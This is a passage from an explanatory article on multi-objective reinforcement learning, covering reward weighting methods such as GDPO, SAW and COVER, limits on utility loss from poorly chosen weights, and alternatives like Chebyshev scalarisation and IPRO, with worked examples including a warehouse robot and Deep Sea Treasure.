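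Rewarding brevity only in correct answers had a far larger effect than any of the weight changes. *GDPO* also reports that the model responded to weights more predictably after this change. That is true of GRPO, where the share of overlong answers rose with each cut in the weight, but with GDPO nearly the whole rise came between 1.00 and 0.75, and the last two cuts had little effect. AIME accuracy with GDPO was 57.7 per cent at both ends of the range, so on this test the lower weight made answers longer without making them more accurate. Average accuracy across all five tests rose slightly, though, from 70.4 to 71.2 per cent.

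### Rewards learned at different speeds

The spread of a reward also changes during training, so weights that start out balanced don't stay that way. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The format reward started to rise quickly only after the correctness reward had levelled off, at 25 to 30 training steps. Once a model has largely learned an objective, the remaining differences between its answers are mostly chance, but a fixed weight applies to them just as it does to real differences.

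He and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers from a model that has nearly mastered one objective and is only starting to learn another. Scores on the nearly mastered objective stay within 0.03 of the average. On the new objective, only the first answer gets any reward, 0.04, which puts it 0.03 above the average. By chance, the same answer is 0.03 below the average on the nearly mastered objective. The two differences cancel, so GRPO gives an advantage of 0 to the only answer that showed progress. The highest advantage, 1.63, goes to an answer that scored well on the nearly mastered objective by chance.

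Standardising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can make this worse. In another four-answer example, the chance differences are only 0.05, but GDPO inflates them to 1.41. Real progress on the other objective becomes 1.73, and the lucky answer again comes out ahead. GRPO would have ranked these answers correctly.

SAW recomputes the weights for every batch instead of keeping them fixed. It makes each reward's weight proportional to the reward's *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A pass-or-fail reward has a coefficient of 3 if 10 per cent of answers earn it, and 1/3 if 90 per cent do. If these were the only two rewards, SAW would give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the example with the cancelled progress, the new objective would get about 99 per cent of the weight. Designers can multiply these weights by fixed priorities of their own.

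The coefficient of variation is the same in any unit, so SAW doesn't correct a poor choice of units when used with GRPO. Gentleness scored from 0 to 100 would keep its tenfold influence. With GDPO, the separate standardisation corrects for the units.

The measured gains are small. On a tool-calling benchmark, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent with GRPO and from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent with GDPO. For a model twice as large, the gains were 0.1 percentage points with GRPO and 1.0 with GDPO. Each figure is an average over four evaluations, so it does not show how much the result would vary if He and colleagues repeated the training. In their experiments, the larger model did worse with plain GDPO than with plain GRPO, the opposite of what *GDPO* found on an earlier version of the same benchmark.

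### When an objective gets worse despite its weight

An objective can get worse even when its weight is positive and the total reward is rising. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of combining objectives, from a plain weighted sum to methods that adjust the weights during training. They trained language models to answer mathematics questions accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak, and the ninth failed to learn.

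The result depended heavily on the model. With the same training procedure on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, seven of the nine methods improved all three objectives, and only the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell on all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A designer who moves a tuned reward to a new base model therefore can't assume it will produce the same trade-off.

Lu and Jiang derive a condition for when an objective improves. After a sufficiently small training step, it goes up if its reward has a positive *covariance* with the total, which means that answers with a high total also tend to do well on that objective. It goes down if the covariance is negative. For a weighted sum, the covariance of accuracy with the total is

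w₁ Cov(accuracy, accuracy) + w₂ Cov(accuracy, brevity) + w₃ Cov(accuracy, clarity)

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers to a question. Two in ten are correct but long and unclear, six in ten are short and clear but wrong, and the other two are wrong, long and unclear. With all weights set to 1, the formula gives 0.16 − 0.12 − 0.12 = −0.08. The correct answers earn 1, which is less than the average of 1.4, so training makes them rarer. The three objectives have equal weight, but brevity and clarity occur together, so the short, clear, wrong answers earn 2.

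Raising the accuracy weight to 1.4 would not stop the decline, since the covariance becomes positive only above 1.5. Even at 1.6, the improvement would be temporary. Correct answers would earn 1.6 against an average of 1.52, so at first they would become more common as the complete failures disappeared. But short wrong answers would earn 2, and as they spread, they would push the average above 1.6. Accuracy would then start to fall, even with the weights unchanged. Lu and Jiang make the general point that the covariance can change sign during training because the model's answers change.

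A method called COVER uses the condition to raise an objective's weight only when its covariance falls below a target. On the mathematics test, accuracy under the plain weighted sum fell by 14.9 percentage points from its peak and ended at 35.8 per cent. With COVER it fell by 10.1 points and ended at 43.5 per cent. On a programming test, the drop was 14.1 points with the plain weighted sum and 9.0 with COVER. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems where all the objectives improved anyway, COVER finished at most 0.02 below the plain weighted sum on each objective.

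## How few weightings are tried, and what that can cost

The effect of a new weight is hard to predict, so a designer usually has to train an agent with a weighting to find out what it does. The warehouse engineer had tried only two weightings when P2 seemed good enough.

Hayes and colleagues' first objection to the tuning loop is that a designer who tries several reward functions sees only some of the possible ones. The policy that finally meets the acceptance threshold may therefore be "arbitrarily far away from optimal utility", meaning the utility the user would have had if someone had systematically examined every solution. *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim and explicitly applies it to tuning the weights of a weighted sum. Both guides state the claim in a sentence, without a proof, so we need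 to work out when it is true.

### Counting the weightings

Suppose a designer considers only weights that are multiples of 0.1 and sum to 1. Choosing a weighting then means dividing ten tenths among the objectives, and with d objectives there are (d + 9)! / (10! × (d − 1)!) ways to do it. The table also shows how long training on all of them in sequence would take, at 15 minutes per run.

| Objectives | Weightings | Training time |
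|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | under 3 hours |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 days |
| 10 | 92,378 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 3,268,760 | 93 years |

Fifteen minutes is very fast for a training run, and the miniature humanoid's reward has 16 terms. GT Sophy needs ten days to train, and at that speed, testing weightings for even five objectives would take 27 years. The experts in Booth and colleagues' sessions tried an average of 4.1 reward functions.

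Steps of 0.1 are also coarse. With ten objectives, only one of the 92,378 weightings, the one with every weight at 0.1, gives every objective a positive weight. In all the others, at least one objective has zero weight and is ignored. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the number of weightings with all weights positive to 92,378, but it also raises the total to about ten million.

The problem is smaller than these counts suggest, because many weightings lead to the same policy. The robot's eleven weightings produce five policies, and P4 alone results from a fifth of the range of delivery weights. An engineer who picked delivery weights at random would miss P4 64 per cent of the time with two picks and 11 per cent of the time with ten.

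So the number of distinct policies matters more than the number of weightings, and how much the policies differ in utility also matters. In the earlier variant where the robot could make any number of deliveries, the front has infinitely many policies. Yet an owner with a true delivery weight of 0.3 would lose only about 0.1 in utility if the engineer used 0.4, and even less with 0.2. With 0.7, the owner would lose 4.3. A designer with this kind of front needs to try only a few weightings, as long as one of them is roughly right.

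Designers rarely know in advance what kind of front they have. If a few runs all produce similar policies, there may be little else to find, or the weights tried may have been close together.

### What the acceptance threshold leaves out

The owner's utility is 5.5 under P2 and 7.5 under P4, so accepting P2 instead of P4 loses more than a quarter of the best available utility. Each delivery adds 0.3 to the owner's utility, so this loss is equivalent to losing 6.7 deliveries an hour.

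The engineer's threshold, a gentleness of at least 4, sets a minimum for the accepted policy but contains no information about the best available policy, which utility loss also depends on. If the robot's hardware had ruled out P3 and P4, the engineer would have made the same two training runs and accepted the same policy, but the best available policy would have been P5 and the loss 1.5. If the hardware had ruled out P5 as well, P2 would have been the best policy and the loss would have been zero.

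A stricter threshold helps only up to a point. Requiring a gentleness of 7 would have led the engineer to P3, and requiring 9 would have led to P4. Requiring 9.5 would have led to P5, which is worse for this owner than P4. The engineer can't tell which of these thresholds is best without knowing more about the available policies or the owner's utility.

The training results are more informative than the threshold. If training is exact, no available robot has a higher weighted sum than P2 under weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so 0.7 × deliveries + 0.3 × gentleness never exceeds 7.5. A robot with a gentleness of 10 could therefore make at most 6.4 deliveries an hour. To an owner with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, that robot would be worth 8.9, the most that any robot consistent with the engineer's result could be worth. So the engineer could have promised such an owner that they would lose at most 3.4 by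 accepting P2. The same reasoning gives general limits on the loss.

### A limit on the loss

Let w be the weighting the designer used and V_w the value vector of the policy it produced. Let w* be the right weighting, meaning the one that matches the owner's utility, and V* the value vector of the best policy under w*. The utility loss is then

w*·V* − w*·V_w = w*·(V* − V_w)

Exact training on w produced V_w although V* was also available, so w·V_w must be at least as large as w·V*. It follows that w·(V* − V_w) is zero or negative. Subtracting a number that is zero or negative never makes the result smaller, so

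loss ≤ (w* − w)·(V* − V_w)

If the designer used the right weights, w* − w is zero and so is the loss. For the robot, w* − w is (−0.4, 0.4) and V* − V_w is (4 − 9, 9 − 4) = (−5, 5), so the limit is 2 + 2 = 4.0, which is twice the actual loss.

A designer who doesn't know V* can't calculate this limit directly, but can use the range of each objective instead. Both of the robot's objectives run from 0 to 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 10 on either one. The loss is then at most ten times the sum of the absolute errors in the two weights. This limit is 1.0 when each weight is off by 0.05, but 8 when each is off by 0.4, which is almost useless for a utility that can't exceed 10.

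An owner could try every weighting in steps of 0.1 and choose the best of the resulting robots. With two objectives, one of the eleven weightings must lie within 0.05 of the owner's on both weights, so the owner would lose at most 1.0. With five objectives on the same scale, the errors in the nearest of the 1,001 weightings can add up to 0.24, so the limit rises to 2.4. With ten objectives it is 5.0, even after 92,378 training runs. These are worst cases, and the actual loss could be far smaller.

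### A limit in proportion to the accepted utility

If no value is negative and every weight is positive, we can also limit how many times better the best policy could be. Let a be the largest of the ratios w*_i/w_i, taken over all the objectives, and let b be the largest of the ratios w_i/w*_i. Then

w*·V* ≤ a(w·V*) ≤ a(w·V_w) ≤ ab(w*·V_w)

The first inequality holds because each right weight is at most a times the weight used, the second because training selected V_w, and the third because each weight used is at most b times the right weight. So the best available utility is at most a × b times the accepted one.

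The product a × b measures how far the designer's weights misjudge the worth of one objective relative to another. The engineer's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make a point of gentleness worth 0.43 deliveries, while to the owner it is worth 2.33, or 5.4 times as much. Here a × b is also 5.4, so the best policy could be worth at most 5.4 × 5.5, or about 30. In fact P4 is worth only 1.36 times as much as P2. With more than two objectives, a × b is the largest such error between any two of them. Changing an objective's units doesn't affect a × b, provided the designer converts both sets of weights to match.

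The limit is loose for the warehouse, but in other problems the loss can reach it. Suppose a designer uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when the right ones are 0.5 and 0.5. Then a is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and b is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the factor is 9. Suppose also that there are only two policies, with value vectors (10, 0) and (0, 90). Both have a weighted sum of 9 under the designer's weights, so training may produce either. With equal weights, (10, 0) is worth 5 and (0, 90) is worth 45, nine times as much. If the second policy were (0, 89.9), exact training would always produce the worse one, and the factor would still be almost 9.

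"Arbitrarily far" is therefore correct across all possible problems. A designer can set an objective's weight wrong by a factor of 100 or 1,000, and for every such factor there is a problem in which the accepted policy is that many times worse than the best one. If the designer knows that no weight is wrong by more than a factor of two, "arbitrarily far" is too strong, because the best policy can be worth at most twice the accepted one.

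### Leaving an objective out

An objective that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero. Its ratio w*_i/w_i is then infinite, so the proportional limit disappears. An agent that earns reward only for deliveries will prefer the value vector (10, 0) to (9.9, 1,000), even if the 1,000 were a million. If the right weights are equal, the owner would gain hundreds of units of utility by giving up a tenth of a delivery per hour, or hundreds of thousands in the case of a million.

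The loss from leaving out an objective is finite if that objective's scale has a maximum. In the warehouse, where gentleness can't exceed 10, training on deliveries alone gives P1 and a loss of 4.5. But the reservoir designer who forgot that people also want a navigable lake never gave navigability a scale, and so has no maximum to rely on.

Leaving out an objective also removes a guarantee. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relies on a classical result that any policy with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto front, provided all the weights are positive. A designer who includes every objective and finds such a policy may still get the wrong trade-off, but no other policy will do better on one objective without doing worse on another. An omitted objective has zero weight, so the result no longer applies. If the engineer forgets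 electricity, two robots with the same deliveries and gentleness earn the same reward even if one uses twice as much power, and training may produce either.

### What the limits assume

Both limits assume that training finds the policy with the highest possible weighted sum. If the trained policy falls short of that sum by ε, the limit on the loss grows by ε. In the proportional version, a policy that reaches only half of the highest sum doubles the factor. Designers who work with large neural networks usually don't know how big these shortfalls are.

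The proportional limit also fails when large penalties make values negative. If a dam policy is worth −50 and the best available one is worth 10, multiplying −50 by a positive number can't give 10. The limit on the difference between the two values still applies.

The most important assumption is that utility is a weighted sum, since otherwise there is no right weighting w* to compare with. *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) examines how well the solutions that are best for some weighting approximate all the others. The answer depends on whether the objectives are costs to minimize or benefits to maximize. With p positive costs, for any given solution, there is a solution that is best for some weighting and whose costs are each at most p times as large. To see why, suppose we weight each cost by 1 divided by its value in the given solution.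 The given solution then has a weighted total of p, so the solution with the lowest total has at most p, and none of its costs can be more than p times the corresponding cost in the given solution.

*Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* reports that no such factor exists when some of the objectives are benefits. For any factor one picks, the collection does worse than that on some problems. An owner who judged the robot by whichever objective it did worst on could therefore lose almost everything, even if the engineer had tried every weighting.

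### Two studies of a clutch

As a practical example, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a *wet clutch*, a clutch with its friction plates in oil, used in tractors and other heavy vehicles. A hydraulic piston presses the plates together. A fast piston engages the clutch sooner than a slow one, but with a jolt that can damage the machinery.

*Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning* (Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2012) describes learning a control signal in simulation and then improving it on a real clutch. According to Hayes and colleagues, the study used one scalar reward with discounting, which captured both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. Their account is slightly simplified, since the team switched to a different reward, based on measured torque loss, when it moved to the real clutch.

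Gagliolo, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, in *Policy search reinforcement learning for automatic wet clutch engagement*, describe an early stage of the same line of work and give the formula for the simulation:

return = γᵗ × c/(v + c)

Here γ is the discount factor, t is the time until the plates touch, v is the piston's speed at that moment, and c is 0.001. The fraction is 1 for a piston that arrives at zero speed and 0.5 for one that arrives at speed c. With γ = 0.5, one extra unit of time halves the return, so waiting is worthwhile only if the fraction more than doubles. With γ = 0.9, an increase of just over 11 per cent is enough.

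This reward is a product, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum in which −log γ is the weight on time. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes time count 6.6 times as much against smoothness. Gagliolo and colleagues chose γ much as other designers choose weights, settling on 0.5 as a good compromise after preliminary tests with higher values. They then ran the experiment 25 times, with 2,000 rounds of learning each time. All the runs ended with similar speeds and times, so training was reliable at γ = 0.5, but repeating the runs could not show whether 0.4 or 0.6 would have worked better. Gagliolo and colleagues left the effect of γ on the trade-off for further work.

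A year after the study on the real clutch, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues compared several ways of combining the two objectives (*On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, 2013). They used a simple search algorithm to try different parameters and examined the approximate Pareto front that each method could reach. Hayes and colleagues report that some of the resulting policies were better than those from the 2012 study.

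This fits their argument, because a team had accepted a controller and a wider search then found better ones. But Hayes and colleagues don't say how much better, or whether "superior" means better on both objectives or only preferable as a compromise, so we can't work out a utility loss. The comparison also involves a single machine, and the studies had two authors in common, Van Vaerenbergh and Ann Nowé, who may have become better at training clutch controllers between studies.

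*Multi-Objective X-Armed Bandits*, by Van Moffaert, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, gives results for a simulated wet clutch. They used no weights and directly varied two settings of the control signal: the length of the first burst of pressure and the depth of a brief dip that slows the piston. A sweep through these settings found only eight Pareto-optimal policies, because small changes in the settings led to very different behaviour. Random sampling found about seven policies that no other sampled policy dominated. A search that concentrated on promising regions found about 222.

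Many of those 222 may be almost identical, and some might not be on the true front, since they were compared only with other policies found in the same search. The result still suggests that this clutch allows many more trade-offs than a rough search finds, but we can't tell from it what the 2012 team lost by using the reward it chose. Van Moffaert and colleagues also note that repeating the training with different weights is not guaranteed to approximate the front well.

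### The case for stopping early

Designers can reasonably defend trying few weightings on the grounds that another training run takes time and money. *Learning strategies for wet clutch control* compared several methods on a test bench and found that all of them eventually gave good engagements. However, reinforcement learning converged so slowly that engineers could use it only to calibrate the clutch beforehand, not during operation. In a Delft thesis, Zeng (2025) similarly objects that producing a large set of solutions takes a lot of computation.

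Whether to stop depends on how much another run is likely to help. Say the engineer has P2 and picks the next delivery weight at random between 0 and 1, so that each of the five policies is equally likely. P3 or P5 would improve the owner's utility by 1.5, and P4 would improve it by 2.0. If the run produced P1 or P2, the engineer would keep P2 and gain nothing. The expected gain is therefore (1.5 + 2.0 + 1.5)/5 = 1.0. With P3 in hand, only P4 would be an improvement, and the expected gain drops to 0.1. If a run is worthwhile only when its expected gain is above 0.5, the engineer should continue from P2 but stop at P3, even though P4 is better.

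So it can be rational to stop before finding the best policy. But this calculation requires the table of policies and the owner's utility, and the engineer has neither. A gentleness threshold of 4 is no substitute, because it stays the same whether a run takes 15 minutes or ten days. The engineer could at least have asked the owner how much better P2 was than P1. The owner would have reported a gain of 2.5 units of utility from a single run, which gave little reason to think that no further gains were possible.

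Whether to stop also depends on how long people will use the system. The owner pays for training once, but the robot's utility is measured per hour. An expected gain of 1.0 is worth 3.3 deliveries an hour to the owner, or about 6,700 deliveries over 2,000 hours of work. Stopping at P2 would make sense only if one more run cost more than those deliveries are worth, and for a company with ten such robots that threshold would be ten times higher. For a prototype that will run for an afternoon, the engineer may well be right to stop.

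Trying another weighting is also getting easier. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that receive the weights as an input, so a designer can change the trade-off without retraining. Such an agent takes effort to train and may not respond accurately to every weighting.

Another argument for the loop is that designers find out what they want by watching agents behave, as Ma and colleagues observed of racing agents. Searching thoroughly for the best policy under a utility function has little point if the designer will revise that function after the first demonstration. This is a good reason to begin with a few rough attempts, but a weaker reason to stop at the first acceptable one. P1 and P2 are both fairly rough robots, so designers can't learn much from watching them about how valuable a gentle one would be.

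It also matters who is watching. If only the engineer sees P1 and P2, the owner learns nothing from them.

A designer can instead train a range of policies and choose between them later. Knox and colleagues point out that this could suit self-driving cars, where a change in the price of petrol or electricity changes how much fuel use should count. But they add that someone often still has to choose the weights before the car can drive. A person also can't usefully compare hundreds of policies, so the designer would need to show a small selection. Software can help choose which weightings to try. For the warehouse, a third run with equal weights would have been enough for the designer to show the owner P3 alongside P2 and ask whether three more points of gentleness were worth two deliveries an hour.

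## Trade-offs that no weighting produces

The engineer would have found P4 with more training runs, because each of the five robots is best under some weighting. But in other problems the Pareto front includes policies that no weighting selects, so a designer who only adjusts weights will never find them.

### The shape of the front

Suppose the hardware ruled out P3, and the most balanced robot that training could produce was B, with value vector (6, 6). B is on the Pareto front because P1 and P2 are rougher and P4 and P5 are slower. With weight w on deliveries and 1 − w on gentleness, B always has a weighted sum of 6, while P2 has 4 + 5w and P4 has 9 − 5w. The sums for P2 and P4 add up to 13, so at least one of them is always 6.5 or more, and B never has the highest weighted sum.

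Some owners would want B anyway. If an owner judges a robot by whichever objective it does worst on, B is worth 6, P2 and P4 are worth 4, and P1 and P5 are worth 0. An engineer who tried every possible weighting would still leave this owner with a utility loss of 2.

A graph helps show why. Each policy is a point, with deliveries on the horizontal axis and gentleness on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The policy with the highest weighted sum is the last point the line touches as it slides up and to the right.

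An elastic band stretched around all the points would mark the edge of their *convex hull*. The last point the sliding line touches is always on this edge. B lies just inside it, below the straight section between P2 and P4, so at least one of those two points is still ahead when the line reaches B. Researchers call a part of the front that bends inwards like this *concave*.

The same conclusion follows from mixtures, without a drawing. A robot that used P2 half the time and P4 the other half would average 6.5 on both objectives, so its weighted sum would be higher than B's under any weighting. That sum is the average of P2's and P4's sums, so at least one of those two sums must also be higher than B's.

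### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard example is Deep Sea Treasure, a small game that Peter Vamplew and others designed as a benchmark. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid 10 cells wide and 11 deep, and moves one cell at a time. The dive ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, and the more distant ones are worth more. The two objectives are a large treasure and a short dive, so the weighted sum is w × treasure − (1 − w) × steps.

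| Treasure | Fewest steps | Weighted sum at w = 0.1 | Weighted sum at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 5 | −4.2 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 7 | −5.8 | −4.6 |
| 8 | 8 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 16 | 9 | −6.5 | −4.0 |
| 24 | 13 | −9.3 | −5.6 |
| 50 | 14 | −7.6 | −1.2 |
| 74 | 17 | −7.9 | 1.2 |
| 124 | 19 | −4.7 | 9.6 |

All ten routes are on the Pareto front, but only the routes to the nearest and farthest treasures ever have the highest weighted sum. They tie when 2w − 1 = 143w − 19, which gives w = 18/141, or about 0.13. At that weight, both have a weighted sum of −0.74, and the best of the other eight has −2.36. A designer who prefers the route that reaches the treasure of 50 in 14 steps can't get it with any weighting.

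The treasure values determine the shape of this front. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) note that the values differ between publications and that one team chose new ones to make the problem convex. So the game proves that weighted sums can miss most of a front, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens in practice. Cassimon and colleagues also consider the game too simple to represent practical problems, since the submarine can occupy only 60 positions.

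### An alternative to adding up

In 2013 Van Moffaert and colleagues compared the weighted sum with *Chebyshev scalarisation*, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point. The ideal point z combines the best value seen so far on each objective, plus a small margin. The method multiplies each objective's shortfall by its weight and keeps only the largest result:

score = the largest of w₁|V₁ − z₁|, w₂|V₂ − z₂|, …

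Chebyshev scalarisation selects the policy with the lowest score. Leaving out the margin, the robot's ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, B falls short by 4 on both objectives and scores 2. P2 and P4 each fall short by 6 on one objective and score 3, while P1 and P5 score 5. The method therefore selects B, which no weighted sum can select. In principle, the designer can make it select any policy on the front by choosing weights that make that policy's weighted shortfalls equal, because any other policy with as low a score would have to be at least as good on every objective.

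Van Moffaert and colleagues tested both methods with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table estimating the return of each action in each state. They kept separate estimates for each objective and combined them only to choose an action. For Deep Sea Treasure they used 11 weightings, in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

The weighted sum found two of the ten routes and Chebyshev scalarisation found eight. With the weighted sum, seven weightings led to the farthest treasure and four to the nearest, so the switch came at a treasure weight between 0.3 and 0.4 instead of at 0.13. This is because of discounting. With γ = 0.9, a treasure of 124 after 19 steps is worth only 18.6 at the start of the dive, which moves the tie to about 0.30.

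The study also compared *hypervolume*, a common measure of how much of a front a method has found. It is the area of outcomes that are better than a reference point but no better than some policy the method found. The reference point here is a dive of 25 steps that finds nothing. The farthest treasure takes six steps fewer than 25, so it covers 6 × 124 = 744. The nearest adds 18 × 1, for a total of 762, which is what the weighted sum achieved. Chebyshev scalarisation averaged 938, and all ten routes together would give 1,155.

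In a second test, a weak car had to rock back and forth to escape from a valley while minimising time, accelerations and reversals. Only part of this front is concave. From 64 weightings, Chebyshev scalarisation found 38 policies that were not dominated by any other policy it found, and the weighted sum found 25. With most weightings, the agent trained on the weighted sum never got out of the valley.

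In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the comparison on Deep Sea Treasure with 400,000 training steps per weighting and ten trials. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which needs no weights and learns many policies in one run.

| Method | Policies found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
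| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

These hypervolumes aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Shah and Jeewa used discounted values and a reference point of −50 on time. With that reference point, the two extreme routes already cover 97 per cent of the area, so missing the other eight trade-offs barely lowers the hypervolume. The count also understates how well Pareto Q-learning did, because the route it missed is not on the discounted front. That route leads to the treasure of 24, which is worth 6.78 after discounting, less than the 6.89 for the treasure of 16, which is four steps closer.

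Chebyshev scalarisation did much worse than in 2013, with three policies instead of eight. Shah and Jeewa observed that both scalarised methods often found policies during training and then lost them. In a larger environment with three kinds of object to collect, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation, with 12 policies and a hypervolume of 71.4 compared with 9 policies and a hypervolume of 49.

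The learner applies the Chebyshev score only to the return still to come, which is probably part of the trouble. Suppose treasure has a weight of 0.15 and steps a weight of 0.85, and the ideal is a treasure of 124 in one step. At the start, the treasure of 50 has the lowest and therefore best score, 11.1. The submarine travels seven cells along the surface towards it. Those seven steps no longer count, so the treasure of 74, now ten steps away, scores 7.65 and looks better. Three steps later, the treasure of 124 scores 6.8 against 7.5 for the treasure of 74. The submarine ends up at the farthest treasure after 19 steps, although the 14-step route to the treasure of 50 scored best at the start. A weighted sum avoids this because steps already taken lower every option's total by the same amount.

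Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) note in *Divide and Conquer* that the 2013 method came without theoretical guarantees. It also gives the designer less control than one might expect. With weights of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure, a single training run passed through six different optimal routes. Van Moffaert and colleagues count this as a strength because it provides more policies to choose from, but a designer who wants the weights to determine the policy would see it as a fault. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) develop the idea further in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, using a weighted Chebyshev function in an actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with an estimate of its value.

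### Mixing the extremes

Defenders of the weighted sum have a good argument that nobody needs the middle routes if the submarine makes many dives and only the averages matter. If it goes to the farthest treasure on two dives out of five and to the nearest on the other three, it brings back an average of 50.2 in 8.2 steps, while the direct route to the treasure worth 50 takes 14. If an average of 14 steps is acceptable, mixing the same two routes brings back about 90 per dive.

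The same is true of all eight middle treasures. Measured from the reference point used in 2013, mixtures of the two extremes have a hypervolume of 1,869, compared with 1,155 for all ten fixed routes together. So the weighted sum, which came last in both comparisons on this game, had found every route needed by a user who cares about averages.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for all discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. When policies can choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state, the set of achievable value vectors is convex, so its front has no dents and every policy on the front is optimal for some weighting. The submarine needs to randomise only its first move, going down to the nearest treasure with probability 0.6 and otherwise heading right towards the farthest.

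Lu and colleagues therefore reject the common belief that weighted sums are too weak to reach the whole front. They concede that existing algorithms miss most of it, partly because these algorithms tend to produce policies that always take the same action in the same state. Weights also can't specify a mixture of policies. At the switching point of 0.6, P2, P3 and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 7. For example, using each half the time gives 8 deliveries an hour and a gentleness of 5.5, and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 7. An engineer who wants that mixture can't get it just by choosing weights, because training at 0.6 might produce any of the others instead.

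To get around this, Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to a coefficient α times the *entropy* of the action probabilities. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus rounds off the front, so each weighting has a single best value vector, which changes smoothly with the weights. Suppose the robot picked P2 or P3 afresh every hour and earned such a bonus for that choice, with α = 0.1. It would use P2 in 27 per cent of hours at w = 0.58, 50 per cent at 0.60 and 73 per cent at 0.62.

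On four simulated robot tasks, their algorithm outperformed earlier methods based on weighted sums and varied less between runs. However, the bonus also rewards unwanted randomness. On a task with a hopping robot, performance fell when they raised α to 0.8.

### When every run has to be balanced

A mixture is balanced only on average. The submarine brings back almost nothing on three dives out of five and stays down for 19 steps on the other two. It never brings back the treasure of 50. If it carried enough air for 15 steps, it would be lost on 40 per cent of its dives, even though the average dive lasts 8.2 steps. If it took the direct route to the treasure of 50, it would always return in time.

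Whether mixtures are acceptable depends on whether the user cares about the utility of the average outcome or the average utility of single outcomes. If u is the utility function and R is the vector of discounted totals from one run, the first is u(E[R]), the *scalarised expected return*, and the second is E[u(R)], the *expected scalarised return*.

For a weighted sum, the utility of the average equals the average of the utility, but the two can differ for an owner who judges a robot by its worst objective. Suppose the robot uses P2 in half of all hours and P4 in the rest. Its averages are (6.5, 6.5), so the utility of the average is 6.5. But in every hour either gentleness or deliveries is only 4, so the average of the utility is 4. If B performs the same every hour, its utility is 6 by both measures. The mixture is therefore the better choice for an owner who looks at monthly averages,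 while B is better for one who has to answer for each hour.

Röpke and colleagues add that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and that in safety-critical settings a random policy can have catastrophic outcomes even if its average results are better. Without randomness, the front may again have concave parts that no weighting reaches.

Their method, IPRO, searches for deterministic policies without using a weighted sum. It repeatedly trains for a policy that beats a given reference point on every objective. For instance, searching for a treasure above 24 in fewer than 17 steps would find the route to the treasure of 50. If training finds no such policy, IPRO rules out that region. At every stage, it gives an upper limit on how far any undiscovered policy on the front could be from those already found, provided training is reliable enough.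 However, the maximum number of searches grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the range of each objective is ten times the acceptable error, the maximum is 19 searches for two objectives and 40,951 for five.

### Rewards that depend on the past

If a non-linear utility is defined on single runs, a designer can turn it into a reward and train on it directly, but the reward then depends on what has already happened in the run. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each step as the change in utility that the step causes, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole run.

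In the earlier run of (4, 0) and then (0, 4), with utility equal to the lower total, utility rises from 0 to 4 on the second step, so that step earns a reward of 4. If the agent had earned (0, 4) on both steps, the totals would be (0, 8) and the second step would earn nothing. The reward for the same step therefore depends on the totals before it. An ordinary algorithm assumes that the current state determines the reward, so the designer would have to add the running totals to the state. This makes the state larger, and the agent needs more experience to learn what to do.

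Even this doesn't work for a utility of averages. One condition that Bowling and colleagues place on preferences is *independence*, which means that a preference between two options must stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. The owner who judges by the worst objective scores an hour of P2 and an hour of P4 at 4 each. By independence, a coin toss between them is as good as either, and so worse than B. An owner who instead applies the worst-objective rule to averages scores the coin toss at 6.5, above B. No reward for single runs, even one that depends on the entire history, can express that preference.

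Weights can still help this owner. With P3 unavailable, equal weights give P2, P4 and all their mixtures a weighted sum of 6.5, compared with 6 for B. The coin toss is therefore among the best policies for that weighting, but it ties with P2, P4 and their other mixtures, so someone has to know to choose it.

### Whether a scalar reward is enough

Vamplew and colleagues were answering Silver, Sutton and their co-authors, who had proposed that maximising a scalar reward is enough to account for intelligence. Silver and his co-authors wrote that a scalar can represent weighted sums, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expected a solution to the general problem to cover those too.

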